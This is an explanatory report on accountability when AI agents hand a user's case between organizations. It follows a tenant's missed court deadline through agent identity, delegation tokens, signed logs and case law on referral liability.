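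Often the best available answer is a probability. Suppose an investigator sends C's agent an urgent request 100 times, using the calendar from the day of the booking, and it finds a suitable slot 40 times. Weighting the two sets of Shapley shares by 40% and 60% gives

A: 0.4 × $4,500 + 0.6 × $6,000 = $5,400
B: 0.4 × $4,500 + 0.6 × $1,500 = $2,700
C: 0.4 × $0 + 0.6 × $1,500 = $900

These amounts hold only if C's agent behaves today as it did then. The experiment also requires C's cooperation and a copy of its old calendar.

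### Who holds the evidence

The tenant has the court papers, her copy of the brief and the time of her appointment. With these she can show that A omitted the deadline, but she can't see whether B's agent asked A a question, what B told C, or whether C had an urgent slot.

The organizations have better evidence than the tenant, but they also have reasons to disclose it selectively. On the Shapley figures, A and C would each save $1,500 by proving that C had an urgent slot, while B would save $3,000 if nobody could prove it. C controls the calendar, so it can produce the relevant page if that helps its case and has little reason to look for it otherwise. Disclosure orders and legal presumptions can reduce this imbalance, but the tenant would usually have to bring a claim first. Her best evidence for a claim is her copy of the brief, which she has only because A chose to send it.

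## Technical proposals to carry identity, permission and records across a hand-off

Several technical proposals would make such evidence depend less on what each organization chooses to keep. B could use an agent ID to identify who runs the agent calling it. B could check what the tenant had agreed to using a delegation token, which is a signed digital record of who authorized which agent to do what and for how long. Signed logs with a common case number would let an investigator trace her case from A to C, and signed acceptances from B and C would record what each agreed to do for her. Companies already use agent IDs and permission tokens in limited settings, but linked logs and signed acceptances between separate organizations are still mostly designs.

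### Who stands behind an agent

At its simplest, an agent ID is a unique number for one running agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Alan Chan and others to describe a fuller ID that also lists the agent's abilities, limitations and links to other AI systems. In one example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal gives it every patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent cannot process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the ID had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

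Chan and others have also argued for shared infrastructure outside the agents that would attribute actions to agents and their users, shape how agents interact, and help people detect and remedy harm.

An ID helps the tenant only if it leads to an organization that can answer to her. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. An owner with many agents can have them recommend one another, so that a poor service appears to have dozens of independent recommendations. Tying each ID to a verified owner would reveal that these recommendations came from agents with the same owner.

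A verified ID would therefore show that organization B runs the agent and give the tenant a legal name to put on a complaint, but it would not show that the agent does its job well, that B could afford to compensate her, or that she agreed to the referral.

No such ID works everywhere yet. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study commissioned by the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that the UK has no definition of agent identity, no requirement to verify agents and no register of the organizations that operate them. A bank therefore can't tell a customer's agent from an impostor. Payment companies and business software suppliers are building separate systems that don't work together, so one platform may still accept an agent's ID after another has cancelled it. Mills wants each agent to have a registered identity linked to a verified person, so that investigators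 can trace an action to whoever authorized it. The FCA must decide whether to act on the review.

Reid and colleagues describe the same gap on the open internet. A commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Although the technical standards are ready, there is no issuer that everyone trusts. Let's Encrypt largely solved a similar problem for secure websites by issuing free certificates automatically, but nobody has the funding or standing to do this for agents.

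The US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity center has a project on identity for software and AI agents. According to *AI Identity* (2026), that project identified the lack of a standard format for a chain of delegations as an obstacle to businesses adopting agents.

### What the tenant allowed each agent to do

Much of the web already uses a standard called OAuth to pass on permission. It lets a traveler's calendar service read her itinerary from an airline, for example, without her giving the calendar service her airline password. South and colleagues extend OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, to AI agents. For the tenant, the process would go as follows:

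1. She logs in to an identity provider, a service such as Google that can confirm who she is.
2. She registers A's agent with the provider, or A's software does so in the background.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to her own ID and the agent's, lists what the agent may do, and gives an expiry date and an address where others can check whether she has withdrawn it.
4. Before acting, B checks the signatures with the provider and compares A's request with the permissions in the token.

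Many agents today log in as their user, so the receiving service can identify only the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent acting for her. If the tenant later disputed a booking, the record would then show that A's agent had made it.

The difficulty starts when B has to call C. *AI Identity* explains that OAuth assumes a person gives consent at the time and that permission passes only once, from one client to one service. A 2020 extension, OAuth Token Exchange, partly solves this problem. A presents its token to an authorization server, the service that issues permissions, and receives a new token to use with B. The new token can identify the tenant as the person served and A as the agent acting for her, and it can grant narrower permissions. B can do the same before it contacts C. A token may also list the earlier agents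 in the chain, but the standard treats that list as information only, so C must not use it to decide what to allow. No widely deployed token lets C verify the whole chain cryptographically.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests tokens that each holder can restrict further without going back to a server. They would build on existing formats called Macaroons and Biscuits, in which a holder can add a condition but cannot remove an earlier one. The tenant's permission might narrow like this:

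| Permission passes | What the new holder may do | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| From the tenant to A | Use her contact details, income records and court papers; arrange a benefits check and one legal appointment | June 19 |
| From A to B | Use her contact details, income records and court deadline; check her benefits and arrange one legal appointment | June 12 |
| From B to C | Use her contact details and court deadline; book one legal appointment | June 10 |

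If C's agent asked for her income records, the check would fail. Someone who stole C's token would get her contact details and the deadline, but not the court papers.

The cryptography guarantees only that permissions never grow. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may still select the permissions at each step, and it can select badly. B's model might omit the deadline as unnecessary for C. The resulting token would still be valid, and C would again book an ordinary slot. The table also allows B to use the deadline but doesn't require B to look at it.

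Someone also has to turn the tenant's wishes into precise permissions. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate plain instructions into formal rules, which the user then reviews. They warn that people may miss errors in the translation, and that if they receive too many approval requests, they will start granting them without reading them.

They suggest that an agent receiving a task from another agent restate its permissions before it starts. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies that it understands the request as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves that interpretation. This resembles the step in I-PASS where the next doctor repeats the essentials back. Restating permissions would catch a misunderstanding about what the receiving agent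 may do, but would catch a missing deadline only if the agents also had to restate the conditions of the task.

### When permission changes partway through

A valid signature shows that someone granted permission, but not that the permission still holds. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes several days, a manager realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's permission system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The seller has a commitment from the buyer's agent, so the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

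A signed token for $20,000 would not have prevented this, because its signature would still be valid after the manager's correction. Short expiry times help. If the token lasted an hour, the old limit could remain usable for at most an hour after the correction, and for half an hour on average if corrections came at random times. A three-day negotiation would then require 72 renewals. Reid and colleagues consider frequent renewal a poor fit for long-running agents, but without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid.

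Majid (2026), in *HGC*, proposes checking permission again immediately before each action. The agent prepares a purchase, but a separate system the company controls, called the host, decides whether to send it. The host would compare the final price with the current $10,000 limit and block the order. An approval would also cover only the exact order the manager saw, so changing the delivery address would require a new approval. A buyer could adopt this rule without the seller's cooperation.

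The host also records when an outcome is unknown. If B's booking request to C timed out, B would not know whether C had made the appointment. B would mark the result as unknown and check with C instead of assuming failure and booking again. Majid's design protects only actions that pass through the host, so an agent with another route to C could bypass it. Majid has not yet reported an implementation or any measurements.

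Withdrawing permission is harder when agents serve several people or organizations. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a design called VERA, which treats permissions as a network and cuts individual links. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to it. If the tenant withdrew her permission from A, B would lose access to her records too, unless she had authorized B separately.

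### Signed permission to spend

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, uses signed permission for payments. A user or organization signs a mandate that authorizes an agent to spend up to a set amount on their behalf. Suppose C has no appointments, and the tenant lets A spend up to $200 on one consultation with a housing lawyer. A presents the mandate with the order. If the lawyer charges $350, the payment falls outside the mandate. If the tenant later disputes a $180 charge, the signed record shows what she authorized.

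The mandate limits what A can spend but not how much she could lose through a mistake. She would lose $9,200 if the lawyer took $200 and missed the deadline. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that AP2 cannot check whether the lawyer did the work well. AP2 also has no built-in way to hold the payment until the work is finished or to take it back afterwards.

Agent payments are already in commercial use. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched its Agent Pay service in Australia in January 2026 for some bank customers, and that the merchant and the banks can each see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe have launched similar services. Mills cites 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026 on the Chinese payment service Alipay. These are the companies' own systems, so little can be inferred from their use about how widely AP2 has spread.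 They show that businesses will check an agent's authority when their payments depend on it, but a free referral to a legal charity creates no such pressure.

### One log in several hands

Reid and colleagues propose linking disconnected records through a tamper-evident log with shared identities. Each organization would keep its own part of the log and sign every entry.

Fingerprints could link the parts. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. When A sends its brief, it records the case number, the time and the brief's fingerprint, and signs the entry. B computes the fingerprint of what it received and signs a matching entry. If B later edited its copy of the brief, the copy's fingerprint would no longer match the one in A's entry.

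This would partly make up for A deleting its records after 30 days. Nobody can reconstruct a brief from its fingerprint, but the tenant has her own copy. A match between its fingerprint and the one in B's log would prove that her copy was genuine. She could check this only while B still had its log, so the organizations would need to agree on a common retention period.

Reid and colleagues stress that a signature shows only that an organization committed itself to a record, not that the record is true. When two organizations sign matching entries about a message, both would have to lie for the account to be false. Events inside a single organization lack this check. For example, C could sign a statement that it had no urgent slots on June 8, and neither A nor B could contradict it. One remedy would be for C to send the referral network a fingerprint of its calendar every night. C could then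 not rewrite the calendar undetected after the tenant complained, although it could still have entered false appointments that day.

Joint logs of this kind are not yet an established service between organizations. Reid and colleagues base the shared log on an existing standard for different principals within one organization and think the idea could extend to several organizations. In open environments, someone would first have to settle who issues the IDs.

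### What the receiver agrees to do

B can acknowledge a task in A2A without promising the tenant anything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the sender and receiver agree on a contract before work begins. The contract would cover the receiver's role, its progress reports, the method for checking the result, and penalties for breaking the terms. It would also protect the receiver, for instance with compensation if the sender cancels. If nobody could check the result of a task, the sender would divide the task into smaller ones until each could be checked.

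After checking the work, the sender signs a receipt certifying which task the receiver completed, on what date and to what specification. In the tenant's chain, B would check C's work and send A the signed evidence. A would then check B's work and confirm that B had properly checked C's.

These receipts, like Medda and Gong's rule for keeping a case open, help only if the task is defined by the outcome she needs. Otherwise A and B could both honestly sign receipts for an appointment on June 24, five days after the court's deadline.

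For longer chains, the paper proposes liability firebreaks, which are points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the person for new authority. Before booking with C, B would have to guarantee the result or go back to the tenant. Even a question such as "May I book you with C on June 24?" would have given her a chance to compare the date with her court papers.

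The paper's method for settling disputes suits her case less well. The receiver puts money into escrow before it starts, and the sender has a fixed period to challenge the result by putting up a matching sum. A panel decides if software can't. If B finished on June 8 and the challenge period lasted a week, it would end on June 15, before the tenant had missed her deadline. An error discovered later would affect only the receiver's reputation. The deposit could also be impossible for a charity. If C had to cover a possible $9,000 loss for each of 20 urgent clients, it would have to set aside

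20 × $9,000 = $180,000

Explicit acceptance also makes it easier to refuse difficult cases. The paper warns that agents could improve their reputations by taking only simple, low-risk tasks, so a tenant with two days left might find nobody willing to take her case. An immediate refusal would still be better for her than an appointment that came too late, because A could then try elsewhere.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a framework rather than a working system, and A2A has no standard fields for the framework's negotiated terms or signed proofs. Reid and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which both agents send a structured statement of the terms before either commits. A and B could add these statements to their existing exchange without escrow or a panel.

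### The tenant's record, field by field

Together, these components would produce a record like the one below. Like Majid's design, it separates the authority for an action from the exact request and the result. It describes the hand-off with A's original brief, on the assumption that A transferred the tenant on June 8.

| Field | Entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | case-4 | A, B and C |
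| Person served | A pseudonym that A can match to the tenant | A |
| Organizations responsible for the agents | Registered names and complaint addresses of A, B and C | The ID issuer |
| Permission | Check benefits and arrange one legal appointment; expires June 19 | Tenant |
| Permission last checked | June 8, 10:04 a.m.; still valid | B |
| Documents received | Court papers, with their fingerprint | A |
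| Brief | Fingerprint of the text; sent June 8, 10:03 a.m. | A and B |
| Binding conditions | None stated | A |
| B's acceptance | Will check benefits and request an appointment; will not check court dates | B |
| Request to C | One ordinary appointment; no deadline given | B and C |
| C's acceptance | Appointment on June 24 at 2 p.m. | C |
| Urgent slots | Not checked | C |
| Outcome | Court deadline missed; $9,000 lost | Tenant |
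| Who answers for the outcome | No one named | – |

The tenant could still lose her money even if every entry in the record were accurate. To prevent that, a person or a piece of software would have to act on the record before June 19. If A's system had received court papers but listed no binding conditions, it could hold the brief until a person had looked at the papers. It could also stop the hand-off if B excluded court dates from its acceptance and nobody else had taken responsibility for them.

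After the loss, an investigator could find A's omission in minutes. The entry for urgent slots would not settle whether C had an urgent slot, and B's share of the loss depends on that. A saved fingerprint of C's calendar would let the investigator confirm that the calendar C provided was the original.

### Privacy, cost and access to the record

A complete record of the tenant's case would show her income, that she is behind on rent and that she sought legal help. If all three logs used the same case number, anyone who obtained them could combine them. South and colleagues warn that the identity provider could also track her agents' dealings across many services and build a profile of her.

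One protection they mention is to use a different pseudonym with each organization. A and B could use one number for the case, and B and C another. But then only B could connect the two numbers, and the case could not be traced from A to C if B deleted its log after 90 days or refused to cooperate. A neutral body, such as the referral network, could keep the list of matching numbers and open it at the tenant's request. The list would attract thieves, though it would not by itself reveal her income or court papers.

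Some credentials let a person disclose only the facts a service needs. The tenant could prove that her income is low enough for free legal advice without revealing the amount. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it performed a calculation correctly without showing the underlying data. B could use one to prove that it had applied the benefit rules correctly, but the proof would require extra computing and would not show that B should have asked about the deadline.

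Cost could exclude the organizations that tenants most need. Mills expects smaller firms to bear disproportionate costs when each payment network or platform has its own requirements. A legal charity might have to install several ID systems, store signed logs for years and pay someone to maintain them. If A's agent referred tenants only to organizations with all of these, it might drop C and send tenants to companies that charge them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that safety could become a "luxury good" and calls for a minimum level of reliability for every user. A network could give C a free ID and a simple form for staff to accept or decline each case. C should still keep its own signing key, because otherwise the network could sign entries in C's name.

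None of these proposals by itself gives the tenant the power to demand the record. Unless a contract or the law requires the three organizations to keep and disclose their logs, they could hold a complete record and refuse to show it to her. A and its partners could avoid this by sending her each signed entry as they make it. She would then have the evidence before any dispute began, and would keep it even if A deleted its own copy.

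## When the organization that sent the user onward is liable

With that evidence, the tenant can consider suing. A is the natural first defendant, because she chose A herself and the trouble began with its brief. She could claim that A itself made a mistake, either in what it told her or in how it referred her. She could also claim that A is liable for B's or C's mistakes. The second claim is harder to win, but it would be her only claim against A if A's own work had been sound.

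The law differs by country and by US state. Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, so a judge would mostly have to apply older rules about doctors, lawyers, banks and schools.

### False statements about the receiver

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travelers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline did not accept claims after the trip, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with that rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused a refund.

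In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between what the flights cost and the reduced fare.

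The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Suppose A had told the tenant, "B will check your court dates."

| What the claimant must prove | Moffatt | The tenant |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant owed a duty of care | The airline was serving a consumer | Likely, if A offers its assistant to consumers as a service |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The airline allowed no claims after travel | B does not check court dates |
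| The defendant was careless | The airline did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | A could have asked B's staff or sent a test brief |
| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to trust another page more | She left the dates to B |
| Relying on it caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown last-minute at full fare | She would otherwise have found the deadline and filed in time |

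Carelessness would be the hardest element for her to prove, because A would be describing another organization's service, whereas Air Canada was describing its own policy. A could say it had reason to believe B if it had only repeated a promise on B's agent card, but not if its own agent had made the promise up.

In the original example, A made no such promise. The tenant would have to argue that the brief was misleading because a summary of court papers that gives no deadline implies there is none. A would answer that the tenant had the papers herself.

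*Moffatt* (2024 BCCRT 149) is a weak precedent. In a message to other private-law scholars, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. But the tribunal's treatment of evidence could help the tenant. Air Canada offered no proof of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that this evidence would not have helped the airline. If A refused to produce its agent's instructions for summarizing court papers, a judge might likewise assume that they would not help A.

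### Careless referral

The tenant has a better claim that A referred her carelessly. She would have to show that A owed her a duty of care, that A breached it, and that the breach caused her loss. Causation is the easiest to show, since she would have filed in time if A had stated the deadline.

The duty is harder to establish because courts are reluctant to compensate people for carelessness that costs them only money, unless the two sides had a contract or some special relationship. In England, *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964) established that such claims can succeed where a defendant has assumed responsibility for its advice. An assistant that reads a tenant's court papers and offers to find her help has come closer to assuming responsibility than a search engine that returns a phone number.

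Doctors and lawyers plainly owe duties to their patients and clients, so courts have had to decide what a careful referral involves. In *Datiz v. Shoob* (1988), New York's highest court explained that merely referring a patient does not make a doctor liable for the next doctor's negligence. But the referring doctor is still liable for their own negligence, such as a careless diagnosis that contributes to the harm.

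*Tormo v. Yormark* (1975) concerned a New York lawyer who passed a case to a New Jersey lawyer, who then stole the client's settlement money. The federal court accepted that lawyers must take care in choosing other lawyers, but held that they can normally trust a state license unless something makes them suspicious. A could make the same argument if it had sent the user to a licensed lawyer or a registered charity. But no one licenses agents that check benefits, so A would need some other reason to trust B.

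A referral fee can increase a lawyer's responsibility. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers at different firms may split a fee only in proportion to their work or if each accepts joint responsibility for the case, and the client must agree in writing. A lawyer who is paid only for the introduction therefore shares responsibility for the outcome, as a partner would. No equivalent rule applies to A and B, although B may be paying A for every tenant.

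A Minnesota case from 1980, *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe*, comes closest to the tenant's situation. Joan Togstad asked a lawyer whether she could sue over the hospital treatment that had left her husband paralyzed. The lawyer doubted she had a case and did not mention the two-year time limit. By the time she consulted someone else, the limit had passed. The state's supreme court upheld an award of about $650,000 against the firm, even though the firm had never agreed to take the case or charged her.

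Copying a date from court papers takes no legal judgment, so A's argument that it is a general assistant and not a law firm would help it less here than it would if the case were about legal advice. A judge who found that A owed her a duty would probably have little trouble finding that A had been careless.

### When A must answer for B

A variation on the example helps show when A is liable for someone else's mistake. A chooses B with care and states the deadline in its brief, but does not send the tenant a copy. B ignores the deadline and asks C for an ordinary appointment.

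In common-law countries, an organization that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, so the tenant would need an exception to hold A liable.

#### Subagents

Agency law governs people and organizations that act for others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* raises the question of whether AI agents qualify, since they have no legal personality. Under the Restatement they do not, because a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. But the company behind A can be the tenant's agent if it agreed to arrange help for her, whether it uses software or staff.

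An agent that appoints a subagent to do part of its job is liable to its principal for the subagent's conduct. If A took on the job of arranging legal help and gave part of it to B, A would be liable to the tenant for B's mistake. If A merely introduced the tenant to B and she engaged B herself, B would be working directly for her, and A would be liable only for choosing B carelessly.

Courts in New York and Massachusetts disagreed over this distinction in 1839. Both had to decide whether a bank is liable when a customer asks it to collect a payment in a distant city and a second bank it hires there makes a mistake. The New York court held the first bank liable. The Massachusetts court reasoned that the customer had in effect authorized the first bank to hire the second on the customer's behalf, so the first bank only had to choose carefully. For checks, the US commercial code now follows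 the Massachusetts rule.

Whether B is A's subagent therefore depends partly on the form of the hand-off. B looks like a subagent if A keeps the conversation and sends B a subtask, especially if the tenant never learns that B exists, but not if A gives her a link. Her case, a live transfer, falls in between. A asked B to arrange legal advice, which suggests that A had taken on that job, but B dealt with her directly, and she may have accepted B's terms. A's terms of service probably deny that it acts as anyone's agent, but courts look at what the parties did as well as the label they chose.

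#### Apparent authority

The tenant might also have thought that B was part of A. Under apparent authority, A can be liable for B's conduct if her belief was reasonable and came from something A did or allowed.

Hospitals have lost cases on similar grounds. In *Gilbert v. Sycamore Municipal Hospital* (1993), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a hospital can be liable for an emergency-room doctor who is an independent contractor if the hospital presents itself as the provider of emergency care and the patient relies on that. A patient who knows, or should know, that the doctor is independent cannot use this argument.

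If A transferred the tenant with the words "I'm connecting you to our benefits specialist", and B's replies appeared in the same window under A's logo, she would have a good argument that A is liable. She would largely lose that argument if A had written, "B is a separate organization, and we don't check its work." If B alone had claimed that the two were connected, A would be liable only if it knew of the claim and didn't correct it.

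#### Duties that nobody can delegate

Some duties are so closely tied to an organization that it remains liable however carefully it chooses a contractor. The leading English case is *Woodland v. Essex County Council* (2013). Annie Woodland was ten when she suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson, which the council had arranged for an outside business to provide. The UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent. Lord Sumption listed five features of such cases:

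1. The claimant is especially vulnerable or dependent, as a child or a patient is.
2. An existing relationship places the claimant in the defendant's care and implies a positive duty to protect him or her.
3. The claimant cannot control whether the defendant does the work itself or uses someone else.
4. The defendant has delegated part of that protective duty, along with its care of the claimant.
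5. The contractor was negligent in performing that very part.

The tenant had no say in how A would find help, and someone facing eviction is arguably vulnerable. But she was never in A's care the way a pupil is in a school's. Lord Sumption also excluded cases where a school has to arrange an activity but not carry it out, and an organization that refers someone is usually only arranging help. The argument for liability would be much stronger if a hospital's agent handed an inpatient's treatment to an outside service.

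### A's defenses

A's independence from B is a defense only to claims about B's mistakes, not to claims about A's own brief. A has four other defenses.

#### Terms of service

A's terms might disclaim responsibility for other organizations, limit damages to $100 and send disputes to private arbitration. *Moffatt* does not settle whether such terms would protect A, because Air Canada referred to its contract without providing the relevant part.

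In *Hedley Byrne*, a bank avoided liability for a credit reference because it had clearly disclaimed responsibility, giving the reference "without responsibility". But both parties were businesses. In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1990), the House of Lords held that a surveyor could not rely on a similar disclaimer against an ordinary home buyer because the disclaimer was unreasonable. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 also prevents a business from excluding its duty to perform a consumer service with reasonable care and skill.

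US courts enforce such terms more often, but not always. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign. An arbitration clause is different because the tenant could still win her $9,000, but without a public hearing.

#### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

A could also argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes and that the tenant should have checked. Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected this argument when Google made it, in a judgment dated May 28.

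Two publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. When someone searched for one company's name and a word for "scam", the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It also linked the publishers to unrelated firms. None of the cited web pages made that connection, and the first one cited did not mention the publishers. The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

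Google argued at the hearing that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is generally liable for a false statement even if further research would refute it. It compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, whom German courts already protect if the front page makes sense by itself. It added that overviews would lose much of their usefulness if users had to check every link.

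A warning may still help under this ruling. The court ruled as it did partly because nothing in the overviews hinted that they might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have led to a different result. For the tenant, the wording would matter more than the prominence. "AI can make mistakes" would not have told her what to check. "B does not look at court dates, so check yours" would have given A a much better defense and would probably have saved her the $9,000.

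Another part of the judgment could hurt the tenant's case. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the publishers lost on one claim because neither overview contained the statement they complained about. Readers might have inferred it, but the court would prohibit an inferred statement only if the inference was inevitable. The tenant also relies on an inference when she argues that a brief that mentions no deadline implies there isn't one.

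The judgment is a preliminary injunction for companies that Google's system defamed, not an award of damages to a user who followed bad advice. Google was set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that support such liability under different laws. Germany's Federal Court of Justice can consider the question in an appeal from the Hamm case. Some claims over AI-generated content still fail. In June 2026, the regional court LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition claims over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents.

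#### Immunity for intermediaries

Many countries protect online services that pass on other people's content. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a hosting service from liability for illegal content its users store, as long as the service does not know about the content or removes it promptly after finding out.

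These rules could protect A if it displayed B's own description unchanged and the description was false. They fit A's brief poorly, because A's agent wrote it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) makes a similar distinction between traditional search, which gives access to other people's words, and AI summaries, which rewrite them as a newspaper article would.

The Munich court made the same distinction. German courts had long treated search engines as indirect contributors, liable only once someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, so neither that rule nor the EU hosting exemption applied. It reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have no adequate remedy, since the websites that Google's system drew on had never made the false claims. That reasoning also applies to A's brief, which nobody else wrote, but it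 applies less to a mistake by B, because the tenant can sue B.

The EU exemption also has an exception that resembles apparent authority. An online marketplace loses its exemption from liability under consumer law if it presents a transaction in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace, or someone under its control, is providing the service.

#### The claim that the AI acted by itself

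California removed another defense with Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can no longer argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A could not escape liability in California by saying that its agent decided on its own to leave out the deadline.

The law does not create a duty of care, so the tenant would still have to prove that A owed her one and had been careless. A could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its agent did not cause it, or that others were at fault. In practice, A may recast "the AI acted autonomously" as "no one could have foreseen what the AI would do". That argument would be weak if a summary left out a deadline, because researchers have shown that summaries tend to lose such details.

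It is also unclear what counts as having "used" an agent. A plainly used its own. If A sent B a subtask, it arguably used B's agent too and could not blame that agent's autonomy, though it could still argue that B, as a company, should have designed its agent to ask about court dates. If A only gave the tenant a link, she was probably the one who used B's agent.

### What UK regulators expect

A regulator can act against a company even if no customer sues. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in the UK. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on March 9, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's conduct just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Businesses should test their agents, monitor them and correct problems quickly. A company that breaks consumer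 law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the customers it harmed.

In one of the CMA's examples, a service whose agent recommends deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. By that standard, A should tell the tenant if B pays for referrals. But the guidance does not make A responsible for B. It covers agents that a business gets from others to use with its own customers, while B is a separate organization with its own service.

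The CMA also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), along with the financial regulator FCA, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of October 30, describes how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together. On November 16 the DRCF wrote to ministers setting out what it expects of companies that launch such agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

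Loosemore adds that the regulators are mainly concerned with consumers and wants the government to set out its own position on agents that use public services. In the tenant's case, a private company might mislead her as a consumer, while a mistake in a benefits claim would involve a public agency with its own appeal process.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published a week after the letter, covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that a technology company could come under financial regulation if its agents arrange loans, help make payments or make investment decisions. A might therefore need the FCA's authorization to arrange a loan for the tenant's unpaid rent, but not to refer her to a legal charity. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital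 for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers.

None of these documents gives the tenant a new right to sue. The Consumer Duty, the FCA's main rule on treating retail customers well, began in 2023 without a right for customers to claim damages in court, although they can complain to an ombudsman who can award compensation. In 2014, the UK gave consumers a private right to redress for some unfair commercial practices, including misleading actions and aggressive practices. That right did not cover misleading omissions, and the tenant's main complaint against A is an omission.

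The position in the United States is similar. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC* in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission considers companies responsible under consumer protection law for what their autonomous agents do. But only the commission can enforce the federal act it relies on, so the tenant would need a claim under state law.

### How heavy the duty should be

Germany's Federal Court of Justice made a strong case for a light duty in its earlier rulings on search engines. It reasoned that people could not find their way around the internet without search engines, and that an engine could not operate if it had to check every page in advance. An organization that refers people to thousands of others could make much the same argument. If it had to pay for all their mistakes, it might stop making referrals or send people only to large companies with good insurance, and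 a small legal charity would be among the first to lose referrals.

The Munich judges thought this reasoning did not apply to AI Overviews, because people can use the internet without them and Google can compare each one with its sources. Google had also offered no credible evidence that liability would make AI in search impossible. Schneier adds that companies would have a perverse incentive to replace professionals with AI if doing so freed them from paying for mistakes. The professional cases somewhat support the view that a duty of care need not end referrals, since doctors and lawyers still make them.

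Much of this disagreement disappears if A is liable for its own carelessness but not for every bad outcome. Suppose a referral is worth $200 to the average tenant, before counting the cases that go wrong. In 1% of cases the tenant loses $9,000, which averages $90 per referral. The service is then worth

$200 − $90 = $110

to each tenant. If A earns $1 per referral and has to cover every loss, it will stop, and tenants will lose that benefit.

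Now suppose A can reduce the losses to 0.2% of cases by spending 50 cents per referral to check for court dates. This prevents an average loss of

0.8% × $9,000 = $72

Under a test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A would clearly have to make this check but would still earn 50 cents per referral, and the service would be worth $182 to each tenant.

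If A had to cover the remaining losses, it would pay an average of $18 per referral and would again stop referring tenants unless it could pass on the cost. Tenants behind on rent may not have $18, though most people would gladly pay that for a service worth $200. A duty of reasonable care keeps the service free, but it leaves two tenants in every 1,000 with a $9,000 loss and no claim against A, so they would have to recover the money from B or C.

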